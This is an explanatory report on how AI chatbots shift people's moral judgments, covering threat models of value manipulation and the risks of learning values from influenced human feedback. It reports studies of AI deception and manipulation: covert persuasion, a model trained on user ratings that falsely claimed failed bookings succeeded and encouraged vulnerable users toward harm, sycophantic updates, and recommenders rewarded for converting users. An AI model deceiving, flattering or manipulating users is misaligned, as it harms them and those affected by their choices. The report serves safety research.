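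The effect may still be smaller when acting takes more money or effort. In the first study, the AI raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points, but people gave only 4.9 percentage points more of their own bonus to the organisation, or about 8p. When they could earn extra donations by clicking up to 100 times, they made 2.3 more clicks, and that increase depended on one petition about child poverty. However, signing and giving are on different scales, and the AI's main task was to get signatures. When the AI's task was to raise money for Save the Children, it had a much larger effect on giving.

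Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that effects on opinions and on actions are uncorrelated. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few points, the 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.55 and from −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible.

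There is better evidence that different arguments work for changing opinions and for changing behaviour. Instructing the chatbot to give people information about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing opinions, but the least effective of the eight at producing signatures (16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others). The conversations from which people said they learned most also changed opinions most, but did not produce more signatures. A chatbot's effect on ratings is thus a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. We therefore can't infer from the small and uncertain shifts in punishment ratings in Hong Kong how much more or less people would have paid to punish.

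The evidence so far suggests that actions requiring some sacrifice are not generally harder for AI to influence than stated judgments. The sacrifices were small in all of these experiments: an email address, part of a £1 bonus, or the discomfort of a lie that nobody could detect. People may well resist more when an AI urges them to risk their savings or send someone to prison.

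## What the results imply for threat models of value manipulation

A change in someone's moral judgment isn't harmful in itself. If a chatbot convinces a manager that promoting an incompetent relative is worse than he thought, his staff may benefit. To judge when such influence is dangerous, researchers use a *threat model*, an account of who influences whom, by what means, and what harm follows. The concern here is *value manipulation*, which means changing what people believe is right or good by means that bypass their reasoning or that they would reject if they knew of them.

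The experiments bear on three threat models, which differ in what has to change before anyone gets hurt.

| Threat | Means | Harm | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator secretly instructs a chatbot to persuade its users | Slanted arguments and omissions | People vote, spend or treat others as the operator wants | Verdicts on what to do; blame or punishment if the operator wants someone excused or ruined |
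| A popular model spreads its built-in values without anyone intending it | Similar advice to millions of people | Moral views converge, perhaps on a mistake | Wrongness judgments or moral inclination, lastingly and in new cases |
| A model trained on users' approval tells them they are right | Flattery | People who have hurt someone don't make amends | Judgments of one's own conduct, then repair intention |

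### An operator with secret instructions

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) uses the incident to illustrate a common fear that a company could change a chatbot's instructions to steer what millions of people believe, less blatantly than in Grok's case.

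Such an operator doesn't need to change anyone's moral outlook. A company that wants customers to forgive a scandal only has to make them blame it less or see a penalty as pointless, even if they still think it acted wrongly. A campaign that wants votes only has to change people's verdict on how to vote. In experiments, a single conversation with a chatbot has changed verdicts, wrongness ratings and political views, but the evidence on punishment is weak and there is almost none on blame. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

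But in nearly all of these studies, the researchers made sure that people discussed the topic being studied. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when researchers don't do this. They built a ChatGPT-like service and recruited registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

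| Movement towards the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| On a 5-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Share on that side of a $1,500-a-month proposal | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point change runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so it may have been nothing at all.

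The chatbot had few chances to persuade. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject in the first five weeks, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but 40% of the group still never encountered it. Rarity isn't the whole explanation, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the covert arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

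Timing also favoured the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect straight afterwards, whereas many people in the covert group had last encountered an argument days or weeks before. The estimated effect of receiving the covert arguments was 0.14 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours, and 0.087 among those with an opening in the previous seven days. These comparisons fit an effect that fades, but they are only suggestive because the study did not randomise who had a recent opening. In a separate test on the same service, a chatbot that presented social media favourably moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations at first, and the effect was 0.101 three weeks later. The tenfold gap between open and covert persuasion would probably have been smaller if the researchers had measured the open conversation's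 effect a month later.

The covert group rated the chatbot slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, by 0.12 and 0.13 points out of 5, and were 0.14 points less inclined to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that this commercial cost would deter companies. However, the covert group trusted the chatbot about as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, so the experiment can't show whether they would have stopped using the chatbot.

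The result is more reassuring about politics than about personal morality. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the service, so an operator who wanted to change views on it would rarely have the chance. By contrast, someone who asks whether their manager behaved badly has already raised the subject and wants an opinion. People ask for personal guidance in about 6% of conversations with Claude. If an operator slanted those answers, the effect might be closer to that of the open conversation.

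An operator could also do more than Velez and colleagues, who kept their instructions restrained to avoid suspicion and didn't train the model to be persuasive. But as they point out, an operator whose chatbot argued harder or slanted answers on many subjects would be easier to catch. Covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outsiders can regularly ask it the same questions and look for changes in its answers.

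### A popular model's built-in values

A model can influence moral views without anyone planning it. Millions of people ask the same few models about their bosses, siblings and former partners. If a model's answers are a little too harsh on favouritism, all its users get advice with the same error, whereas the errors of a million friends would partly cancel out.

To change a society's values, AI advice has to lean consistently one way. ChatGPT's early answers to the trolley problem contradicted one another, so they would have pushed some users towards sacrificing one person and other users away from it. The change also has to last and extend to cases that people never discussed with the model. The experiments provide some evidence that changes last but very little that they extend to new cases, because the follow-ups mostly reused the original cases.

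If a general change did occur, it wouldn't have to be large to matter. Suppose that a population's wrongness ratings of the manager's promotion follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and that people who rate it above 6 would complain about it. With Z as the number of standard deviations above the mean, the share who would complain is

before: P(Z > (6 − 5) / 2) = P(Z > 0.5) ≈ 31%

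after a rise of 0.5 points: P(Z > (6 − 5.5) / 2) = P(Z > 0.25) ≈ 40%

In a country of 100 million adults, that is about 9 million more people. The share above 8 grows even more in proportion, from 6.7% to 10.6%, and people with such strong views may be the most likely to act on them.

The harm might instead depend on punishment ratings, for instance if people above 6 would want the manager dismissed. In Hong Kong, punishment ratings moved 43–69% as far as wrongness ratings. If that very uncertain ratio held, and punishment ratings had the same mean and spread as wrongness ratings, they would rise by 0.22 to 0.35 points, and the share above 6 would reach 35–37% instead of 40%. A smaller shift in punishment than in wrongness would therefore reduce this danger but not remove it.

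The example assumes that everyone's rating rises by half a point, which is far too much to expect. Only about one in seven American adult internet users say they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people. If the rise were limited to them, the share above 6 would go from 31% to about 32%. The share would rise by about the same amount if the whole population shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, as in the covert persuasion result. Velez and colleagues note that effects of this size could still matter in a close election.

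A model can also narrow the range of views without moving the average. If everyone's rating moved a tenth of the way towards 5, the standard deviation would fall from 2 to 1.8 and the share above 8 from 6.7% to 4.8%. People might argue less as a result, but there would also be fewer dissenters, who are sometimes right.

#### Decay, repetition and opposing influences

Most of an AI's effect on political opinions can fade within five to ten months, as it did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Users of a popular model return to it, though, and may hear the same kind of advice again before the first effect has gone. If each conversation moves a rating by s points and a fraction r of the accumulated shift remains by the next one, the total approaches

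s + sr + sr² + ... = s / (1 − r)

In the social media test, about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. Someone who had a relevant conversation every three weeks and moved 0.1 points each time would end up 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 points from where they started.

This assumes that the tenth conversation changes views as much as the first, but the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Weekly surveys during the covert experiment found no clear growth in the effect. Velez and colleagues also used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances to persuade them. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, but the top third's views shifted no more than the bottom third's. Eight weeks of brief mentions may be a poor guide to years of asking for advice, but nobody has yet shown that such influence accumulates.

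People also hear from relatives, colleagues, newspapers and rival models, which may counter a model's influence. When the military cadets' assistant reversed its advice, nearly all the cadets who had followed it the first time changed their choice again. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but never more confident, even when the chatbot had instructions to strengthen those views. If moral views respond in the same way, a popular model might leave people less sure of their views without winning them over. People who are unsure are easier for the next speaker to persuade. Competing sources therefore protect people from manipulation, but less so if rival models share the same values or if people stop asking anyone else.

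### A model trained on approval

Flattery does most of its harm to someone who isn't in the conversation, such as a partner who never gets an apology. That harm requires users to become less willing to make amends, not just to feel more in the right. In the live chats about real conflicts, flattered users were less willing to make amends than criticised ones, but this gap was smaller than the gap in how right they believed they were, and the criticism may have caused some or all of the difference in willingness.

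*Who's in Charge?* shows how often people hand such judgments to a chatbot. Its four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They define *value judgment distortion* as a person making value judgments that aren't true to their own values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion, which arises when users delegate moral judgments to the AI. Another Claude model graded each conversation. The examples come from the grading scheme, and the rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

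| Potential for value judgment distortion | What the user does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly relies on it for verdicts ("tell me if I'm a good person") | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically hands over moral judgment ("I only trust your ethical guidance") | 1 in 2,100 |

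At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have nearly 48,000 severe cases daily. The numbers are rough. More than 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

In the moderate and severe conversations, Claude most often judged somebody's character, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". It also declared actions right or wrong, assigned percentages of blame and said what people deserved. Users therefore receive verdicts on wrongness, blame and something close to punishment, although experiments have hardly tested how such verdicts affect judgments of blame. Nearly all of these users had asked for a verdict, and few argued with it.

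The researchers found no conversation in the main sample in which someone's value judgments had actually become distorted. They did find signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. The absence of distorted value judgments is weak reassurance, because the method relied on signs within a single conversation, such as an expression of regret. Someone who had fully adopted the AI's values would have nothing to regret, and someone who came to regret it a month later would have little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. The method would probably find few cases whether distortion was very rare or very thorough.

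A separate sample, of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, did contain some cases of actual distortion. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, but less often than average to those with actual distortion of values or actions. The lower ratings are partly due to the method, since regret was one of the signs used to classify a case as actual.

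The higher ratings support the fear that training on approval encourages flattery and ready-made verdicts, but they don't prove it, because users chose which conversations to rate and never saw the alternative reply. The researchers also tested a *preference model*, which scores replies during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite this behaviour, and picked the ones the preference model scored highest. Those replies were about as likely as average to take over the user's judgment. On this evidence, training with a preference model wouldn't make the problem much worse, but wouldn't fix it.

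### Where legitimate persuasion ends

Many people would not call this manipulation if the AI only gave them good reasons. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by how the influence works. Rational persuasion has an open aim, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves people free to think them over. Manipulation bypasses or weakens people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. On this view, the process of manipulation is harmful even if it fails, because it doesn't respect the person's deliberation. It does further harm if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off.

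The Hong Kong chatbot is a hard case for threat models of value manipulation because its instructions called for ordinary considerations that participants could weigh for themselves. A good argument is no worse for coming from a biased source. Lawyers, priests and friends all argue for one side, often without saying so, and nobody works out their morality alone. Someone who realises that the promotion ended a colleague's career has learned something true, whatever the motive for pointing it out.

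However, the chatbot posed as a neutral coach and chose its side regardless of the merits of the case. It would have argued the opposite if a participant had answered 3 instead of 7. People who know that a lawyer is paid to take one side can discount what they hear and look for the other side. These participants had no such warning, and true points can still mislead when they are selected to support one side. Many participants would surely have objected if they had known. This objection seems decisive against this chatbot, but it is an objection to the concealed aim, and the same arguments would be legitimate from an advisor that openly took a side.

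Telling people that they are talking to an AI may not be enough to protect them from manipulation. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages moved views by almost 10 points whether they were labeled as written by an AI or by a human expert, though most participants believed the label. Participants may have been judging the arguments, which are equally good from either source, but the result could also mean that the label gave them no protection. The label identified only the author, and readers need to know what the author wants in order to discount a slanted message.

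Deference makes it harder to distinguish honest advice from manipulation. If people adopt a recommendation whether or not it comes with reasons, as the laptop experiments suggest, even an honest advisor partly bypasses their reasoning. *Who's in Charge?* treats values as something each person must discover for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its own judgments risks disempowering people, even if it is meant to help. But people have always got many of their values from parents, teachers and friends, and nobody can identify a set of values free of such influence. Withholding a verdict also has drawbacks. A person who asks whether it was wrong to hit their partner should get a plain answer rather than an invitation to explore their values.

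A more workable test may be whether people still endorse their new judgment after learning how they came to it and hearing the best case for the other side. At the end of an experiment like the one in Hong Kong, researchers could tell participants what the chatbot's instructions had been, present the opposing arguments, and ask for a final rating.

Flattery from a model trained on approval fits badly into any definition of manipulation that requires a manipulator, because nobody intends it and users ask for it. Yet it works through a familiar bias, people's wish to think well of themselves. If a flattered user doesn't apologize to their partner, the partner is no better off because nobody intended the flattery.

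### How safety frameworks and EU rules treat manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm", as Akbulut and colleagues explain. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The Code is voluntary, since companies can show that they comply with the Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A chatbot that secretly made its users slightly harsher on favouritism would probably not break Article 5, because it would be hard to show significant harm to anyone.

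AI companies' frameworks mostly describe manipulation as something that bad actors do with a model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes, under misuse, an exploratory threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and so add to the risk of severe harm. The misuse category fits an operator who gives a model secret instructions, but not values that spread unintentionally or flattery that nobody asked developers to build in.

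In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which covers the most severe risks. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. A safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that persuasion is hard to evaluate before a model's release and is a vaguer risk than others, such as help with chemical weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written later to meet European and Californian requirements, again includes harmful manipulation among its key risks. Anthropic covers it in a compliance framework from December 2025, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on it.

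Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards.

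The tests measured beliefs and behaviour. People rated a policy or supplement from 0 to 100 or divided money between two funds. They could then act on their choice, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. Manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies about policies with instructions to use them and in 8.8% without, but the instructions often made no detectable difference to how many people changed their minds. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change. Counting such tactics is therefore a poor way to measure influence. A large change also doesn't show that people were manipulated, because sound arguments can produce one too.

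Someone's support for a policy may reflect their values, but these tests didn't measure how wrong people thought an act was, whom they blamed or what penalty they wanted. The tests also measured support in the same session as the conversation. To test for value manipulation, researchers would need to ask people about wrongness, blame and punishment in cases they had never discussed with the model, and ask again weeks later.

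Checking the model's answers takes fewer resources, but it works better for some threats than for others. Auditors can detect an operator's manipulation by comparing a chatbot's answers before and after its instructions change. They have no such baseline for built-in values, because nobody knows what answer a neutral model would give about the manager. Flattery is easier to check, because an auditor can describe each quarrel to a model twice, once from each person's side, and count how often it tells both people they were right.

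## Which human judgments an AI should learn values from

Developers get many of a model's built-in values from people's judgments. In *value learning*, a computer infers what people care about from their ratings, choices and reactions, so that an AI system can aim for it. But if conversations with one model change people's judgments, developers may end up teaching the next model values that came from the last one.

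### Inferring values from choices

Suppose developers want a chatbot to give good advice to the company whose manager promoted a relative. They show people two replies, one recommending that the company reverse the promotion and one recommending that it let the promotion stand, and ask which is better. Nobody has to say how much better. The developers work that out from how often people choose each reply, using a standard model of choice called the *Boltzmann model*, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × value). With two options, A and B, this gives

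P(A) = exp(β × V(A)) / [exp(β × V(A)) + exp(β × V(B))]

V is the value people place on an option, and β is how reliably they choose the better one. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost never make a mistake. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) notes that the model is right in one important way, because it predicts that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. With β = 1, the model predicts that people choose the better option 73% of the time if it is better by 1 and 95% if it is better by 3.

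Developers use the formula in reverse:

V(A) − V(B) = ln(share choosing A / share choosing B) / β

If β = 1 and 73% of people prefer the reply that recommends reversing the promotion, that reply's value is 1 higher than the other's. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, developers fit a *reward model* to thousands of such comparisons and then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

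Real people don't choose exactly like this. To do so, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, they would have to know the value of every option perfectly. If they are still finding out what they want, their choices may reveal only which option they prefer in each situation, not how the other options compare.

### When the learner has changed the judgments

Suppose 60% of people would prefer to reverse the promotion, but 73% prefer it after talking with a chatbot that argues for strictness. Before the conversation, the difference in value between the two options is ln(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.4. Developers who collect choices only after the conversation will infer a difference of 1.0, and the next version of the chatbot will argue more strongly for strictness.

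The developers can't tell from these choices that the chatbot influenced them, because a difference of 0.4 plus a push of 0.6 from the chatbot produces the same 73% as a difference of 1.0 and no push. Asking more people doesn't help, because a larger sample averages out random mistakes but not a push that moves most people in the same direction.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes letting β vary with the context, so that choices made under a likely bias count for less. This helps if developers know which choices to distrust and have better ones to rely on. If every choice was made after the conversation, developers can't recover the original 60% by adjusting β. They need choices from some people who haven't talked to the chatbot.

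### Which of a person's changing preferences should count

So far, the chatbot has changed people's judgments by accident. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can also reward a system for changing them.

In one of their examples, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, or do nothing. Bob hates the first one and rates it −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. If doing nothing counts as 0, showing him conspiracy theories for H steps earns

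−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

Over three or more steps, the system therefore gets higher total ratings by converting Bob than by leaving him alone. Maximising his ratings is enough to lead it to manipulate him, even if nobody gives it that goal.

The original Bob would never want to see this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist. The converted Bob would always want to see it. No way of treating Bob is best by both standards, so the designer has to decide whose ratings count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options, including these four:

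| Preferences that count | What the best system does | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Those Bob has at each moment | Converts him, given more than two steps | Rewards influence |
| Those he has at the end | Converts him, even in a single step | Rewards influence even more |
| Those he has at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one | Locks in whatever he first believed |
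| All those he could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as good as doing nothing | Nothing | Often forbids any action |

They compare the usual form of RLHF to the second option because people judge a reply after reading it, when it has already affected them.

The numbers are invented, so the example shows that this failure is possible, not that it is common. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers could describe influence that most of us would welcome. A teenager might hate his first few piano lessons and then love playing, and his ratings could be the same as Bob's. A designer therefore can't tell from the ratings which influence is acceptable.

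Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and think that the fourth option would usually recommend doing nothing. They propose limits on how a system may change people. One is *reflective endorsement*, which rules out a course of action if people would look back on it with too much dissatisfaction, judging by the preferences they ended up with. By itself, this limit would permit Bob's conversion, since the converted Bob has no complaints. Ruling it out would depend mostly on the other limits they want, on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs. They offer the proposal as a sketch, not a finished method.

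### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether manipulation would appear when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. They trained it over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the part of users.

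In one setting, a user wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as drugs or violence, and some gave it a thumbs-up for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else suitable advice. It could recognise the 2% because their background descriptions portrayed them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but Williams and colleagues report that other cues worked too.

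The obvious remedies only partly helped. In the setting about temptations, the chatbot stayed harmful even when standard safety datasets made up as much as three-quarters of its training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change.

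Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they had written to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows what training does with exploitable feedback, but not how many real users would give it. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found a smaller effect from a biased minority. A model's deception rate rose from 26.9% to 30.5% when 10% of users were biased, and to 33.5% when 50% were, so more than half of the increase had already occurred at 10%.

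*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users gave to about one reply in a thousand. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but it scored lower on helpfulness and safety than a version trained without hearts. When training pushed too hard for hearts, the chatbot started ending its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!"

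Meta's reward model predicted hearts very well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its scores and the change in how many hearts users gave across ten versions of the chatbot. But it also gave lower scores to proper refusals, because people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. That is useful for a company to know, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot's advice was right.

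In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it notably more flattering. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post that reproduces the company's first statement, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Because several things changed at once, nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed. But users like flattery, and they gave a thumbs-up more often than average to Claude conversations in which they were at risk of handing over their moral judgment. Their approval is therefore a poor source of moral values.

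### Close calls

People's answers change even if developers ask them carefully considered moral questions instead of relying on their approval. The answers change most on the questions an AI could learn the most from.

In their kidney studies, Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much priority each person gave to each patient. People changed their answers most when they gave the two patients similar priority. An AI learning values from people needs those answers, because they show where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. Everyone prefers a patient who is better off than the other on every count, so asking about such a pair teaches the AI almost nothing.

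In the Boltzmann model, the information one answer gives about a difference in value is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing A. This is 0.25 for an even choice and 0.0475 when people choose A 95% of the time, so one answer to the even choice gives about as much information as five answers to the other. A chatbot can also change people's answers most on the more informative questions. With β = 1, a push that adds 0.4 to the difference in value raises the share choosing A from 50% to 60% for the even choice, but only from 95% to 96.6% for the other.

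Errors on close calls also do more harm in training than errors on clear ones. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on human comparisons after reversing some of the answers. Reversing the closest 30% of calls nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned, while reversing the clearest 30% left most of it intact. The usual check on a reward model, the share of comparisons it gets right, is poor at catching reversed answers. That share fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed a random 10% of them.

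Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. Two models of the same person from different sessions predicted the same choice for about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73–75% for models of two different people. This gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions and so had much more data. Even an imaginary person who followed a fixed rule perfectly would have reached only about 88% between sessions. People do change from one session to the next, but less than the raw figures suggest.

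A larger study with the same kind of question found similar instability. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people over three to five sessions, who changed 6–20% of their answers on average, depending on the pair. AI models' error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher when predicting the choices of the least stable people than those of the most stable.

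Some participants relied on fewer and fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have got tired or worked out what really mattered to them. Developers would want to ignore the first kind of change and follow the second, but Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell them apart from the choices alone. They recommend also asking people for their reasons. That would help, though people who have talked with a chatbot may well repeat reasons it gave them.

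### Learning norms from punishment

How people treat wrongdoers may be a better guide to their values than what they say. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) explored this idea in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, using simulated agents that could punish one another with a "zap". Every agent could see a record of all the zaps and used it to learn which behaviour the group disapproved of. It then received a small reward for zapping an agent whose behaviour the group would disapprove of, and a larger penalty for zapping one whose behaviour it wouldn't.

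In one game, agents planted and ate berries of three colours, which grew faster when one colour dominated. Half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green. With the rewards for following the group, the agents coordinated better and earned more on average, but some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early and punished those who didn't help, everyone learned to enforce blue, and it became hard for the group to switch to another colour.

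An outsider who tried to learn the group's values from its punishments would conclude that the group cared about blue berries. They would also misread some of the zaps, because agents sometimes zapped rivals just to get to the berries first. The game shows that consistent, costly punishment can uphold a norm that nobody wants. But we can't use it to estimate how often human norms go wrong in this way, because Vinitsky and colleagues built their agents to follow the group.

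### Comparing the signals

The table rates eight possible signals, using the evidence on how AI influences people as well as the research on value learning.

| Signal | Resistance to AI influence | Noise | Fit with what we want learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness ratings | Low in doubtful cases | Moderate, and worse for close calls | Good for how bad an act is |
| Blame | Almost untested, but new facts change it quickly | Varies with the wording | Good for judging people, poor for judging acts |
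| Stated punishment | Perhaps higher, but the evidence is weak | High when no penalty is customary | Mixed: also depends on luck and on what a penalty would achieve |
| Costly punishment | Untested | High: people differ widely in what they will pay | Mixed: also depends on self-interest and the alternatives |
| Verdicts on what to do | Low: a bare recommendation can be enough | 6–20% of kidney choices change | Good for decisions, but silent on the reasons |
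| Approval clicks | Very low: training can teach a chatbot to win them | High: few people click | Poor: they show whether people liked the reply |
| Judgments recorded before any AI contact | Complete against AI, none against anyone else | As for the question asked | Good, but possibly uninformed or out of date |
| Judgments reaffirmed after disclosure | Probably higher, but untested | Probably lower, if people think again | Best, if people really think again |

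The last two signals concern when people give a judgment, so developers can combine either with any question about wrongness, blame, punishment or what to do.

Only judgments made before any contact with AI are certain to be free of a chatbot's influence. But they will get harder to collect as more people use AI, and those who still avoid it may have different values from everyone else. An easier approximation is to ask randomly chosen people for their judgments before they discuss the subject with the model that developers are training. This doesn't remove the influence of earlier conversations, but comparing their answers with those of people who have had the discussion shows how much the model changes people's judgments.

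Reaffirmation means telling people how a chatbot tried to influence them and asking whether they stand by their new view. But people may stand by almost anything. Wu had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot replies, then sometimes presented the reply they had rejected as their choice and asked them to explain why it was better. They didn't notice the switch in 91% of 200 such cases, and some praised features of the rejected reply. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

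These were short, unfamiliar texts, and the explanation page didn't show the two replies side by side. People notice more switches when they care about the subject. Wu cites earlier research in which people caught 33–50% of such switches on moral and political questions at the time, but they still missed at least half. Asking "Is this still your view?" is therefore a weak test. Developers should have people judge the case again without showing them their last answer, and add a case they have never discussed.

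Wrongness ratings collected before any discussion with a model look like the best starting point for teaching it how bad an act is, supplemented by fresh judgments after disclosure in cases where discussion changes people's minds. Verdicts are better suited to teaching it what to recommend, as long as developers also collect reasons. A system that will advise on penalties needs punishment judgments, but they are a poor substitute for asking about wrongness.

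### Resistance is not validity

A judgment can be hard for a chatbot to change and still be a bad measure of what developers want to know. Even if punishment ratings change less than wrongness ratings, as the Hong Kong results hint, that alone is not enough reason for developers to prefer learning from them.

Suppose developers want to learn how wrong people would consider the manager's promotion after careful thought. They ask 100 people for each kind of rating and put both on the same scale. A chatbot has pushed the average wrongness rating up by 0.5 points, but the average punishment rating by only 0.2. By bad luck, the company lost its biggest client soon after the promotion. Outcomes influence punishment much more than wrongness, and this one adds another 0.6 points to the punishment rating. With a standard deviation of 2 points, each average has a variance of 2² / 100 = 0.04. The expected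 squared error, a standard measure of how far an estimate is likely to miss, is

expected squared error = bias² + variance

wrongness: 0.5² + 0.04 = 0.29

punishment: (0.2 + 0.6)² + 0.04 = 0.68

The chatbot moved the punishment rating less than half as far as the other rating, yet its expected squared error is more than twice as large. Asking 10,000 people instead of 100 would nearly eliminate the variance, but the error would still be about 0.64 for punishment and 0.25 for the other rating.

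If the company had instead had good luck, winning a big client, and punishment ratings had fallen by 0.6, the two biases would partly cancel. The error would be (0.2 − 0.6)² + 0.04 = 0.20, lower than the 0.29 for wrongness. But over equal numbers of lucky and unlucky cases, the average error for punishment would be 0.44, well above that for wrongness. Punishment would be the better measure on average only if luck shifted it by less than about 0.46 points in either direction.

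Whether the 0.6 is an error depends on what the developers want the system to learn. When Kneer and Machery let people compare a lucky and an unlucky wrongdoer directly, a large minority still gave them different punishments. If those people would stand by that difference after thinking it over, a system that advises on penalties arguably should learn it, but a system that is learning how wrong acts are should not. Developers can remove most of this outcome bias by asking people to judge the act before telling them how it turned out. The effect of persuasion is harder to remove, because people who have heard an argument can't go back to judging as if they hadn't.

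### Does protecting judgments freeze moral error?

Many societies once accepted slavery. An AI system that learned its values from those societies and treated every later change of mind as contamination would have kept defending slavery. Some of today's moral views are presumably wrong too, and a system that learns only from judgments people made before any contact with AI would preserve those mistakes.

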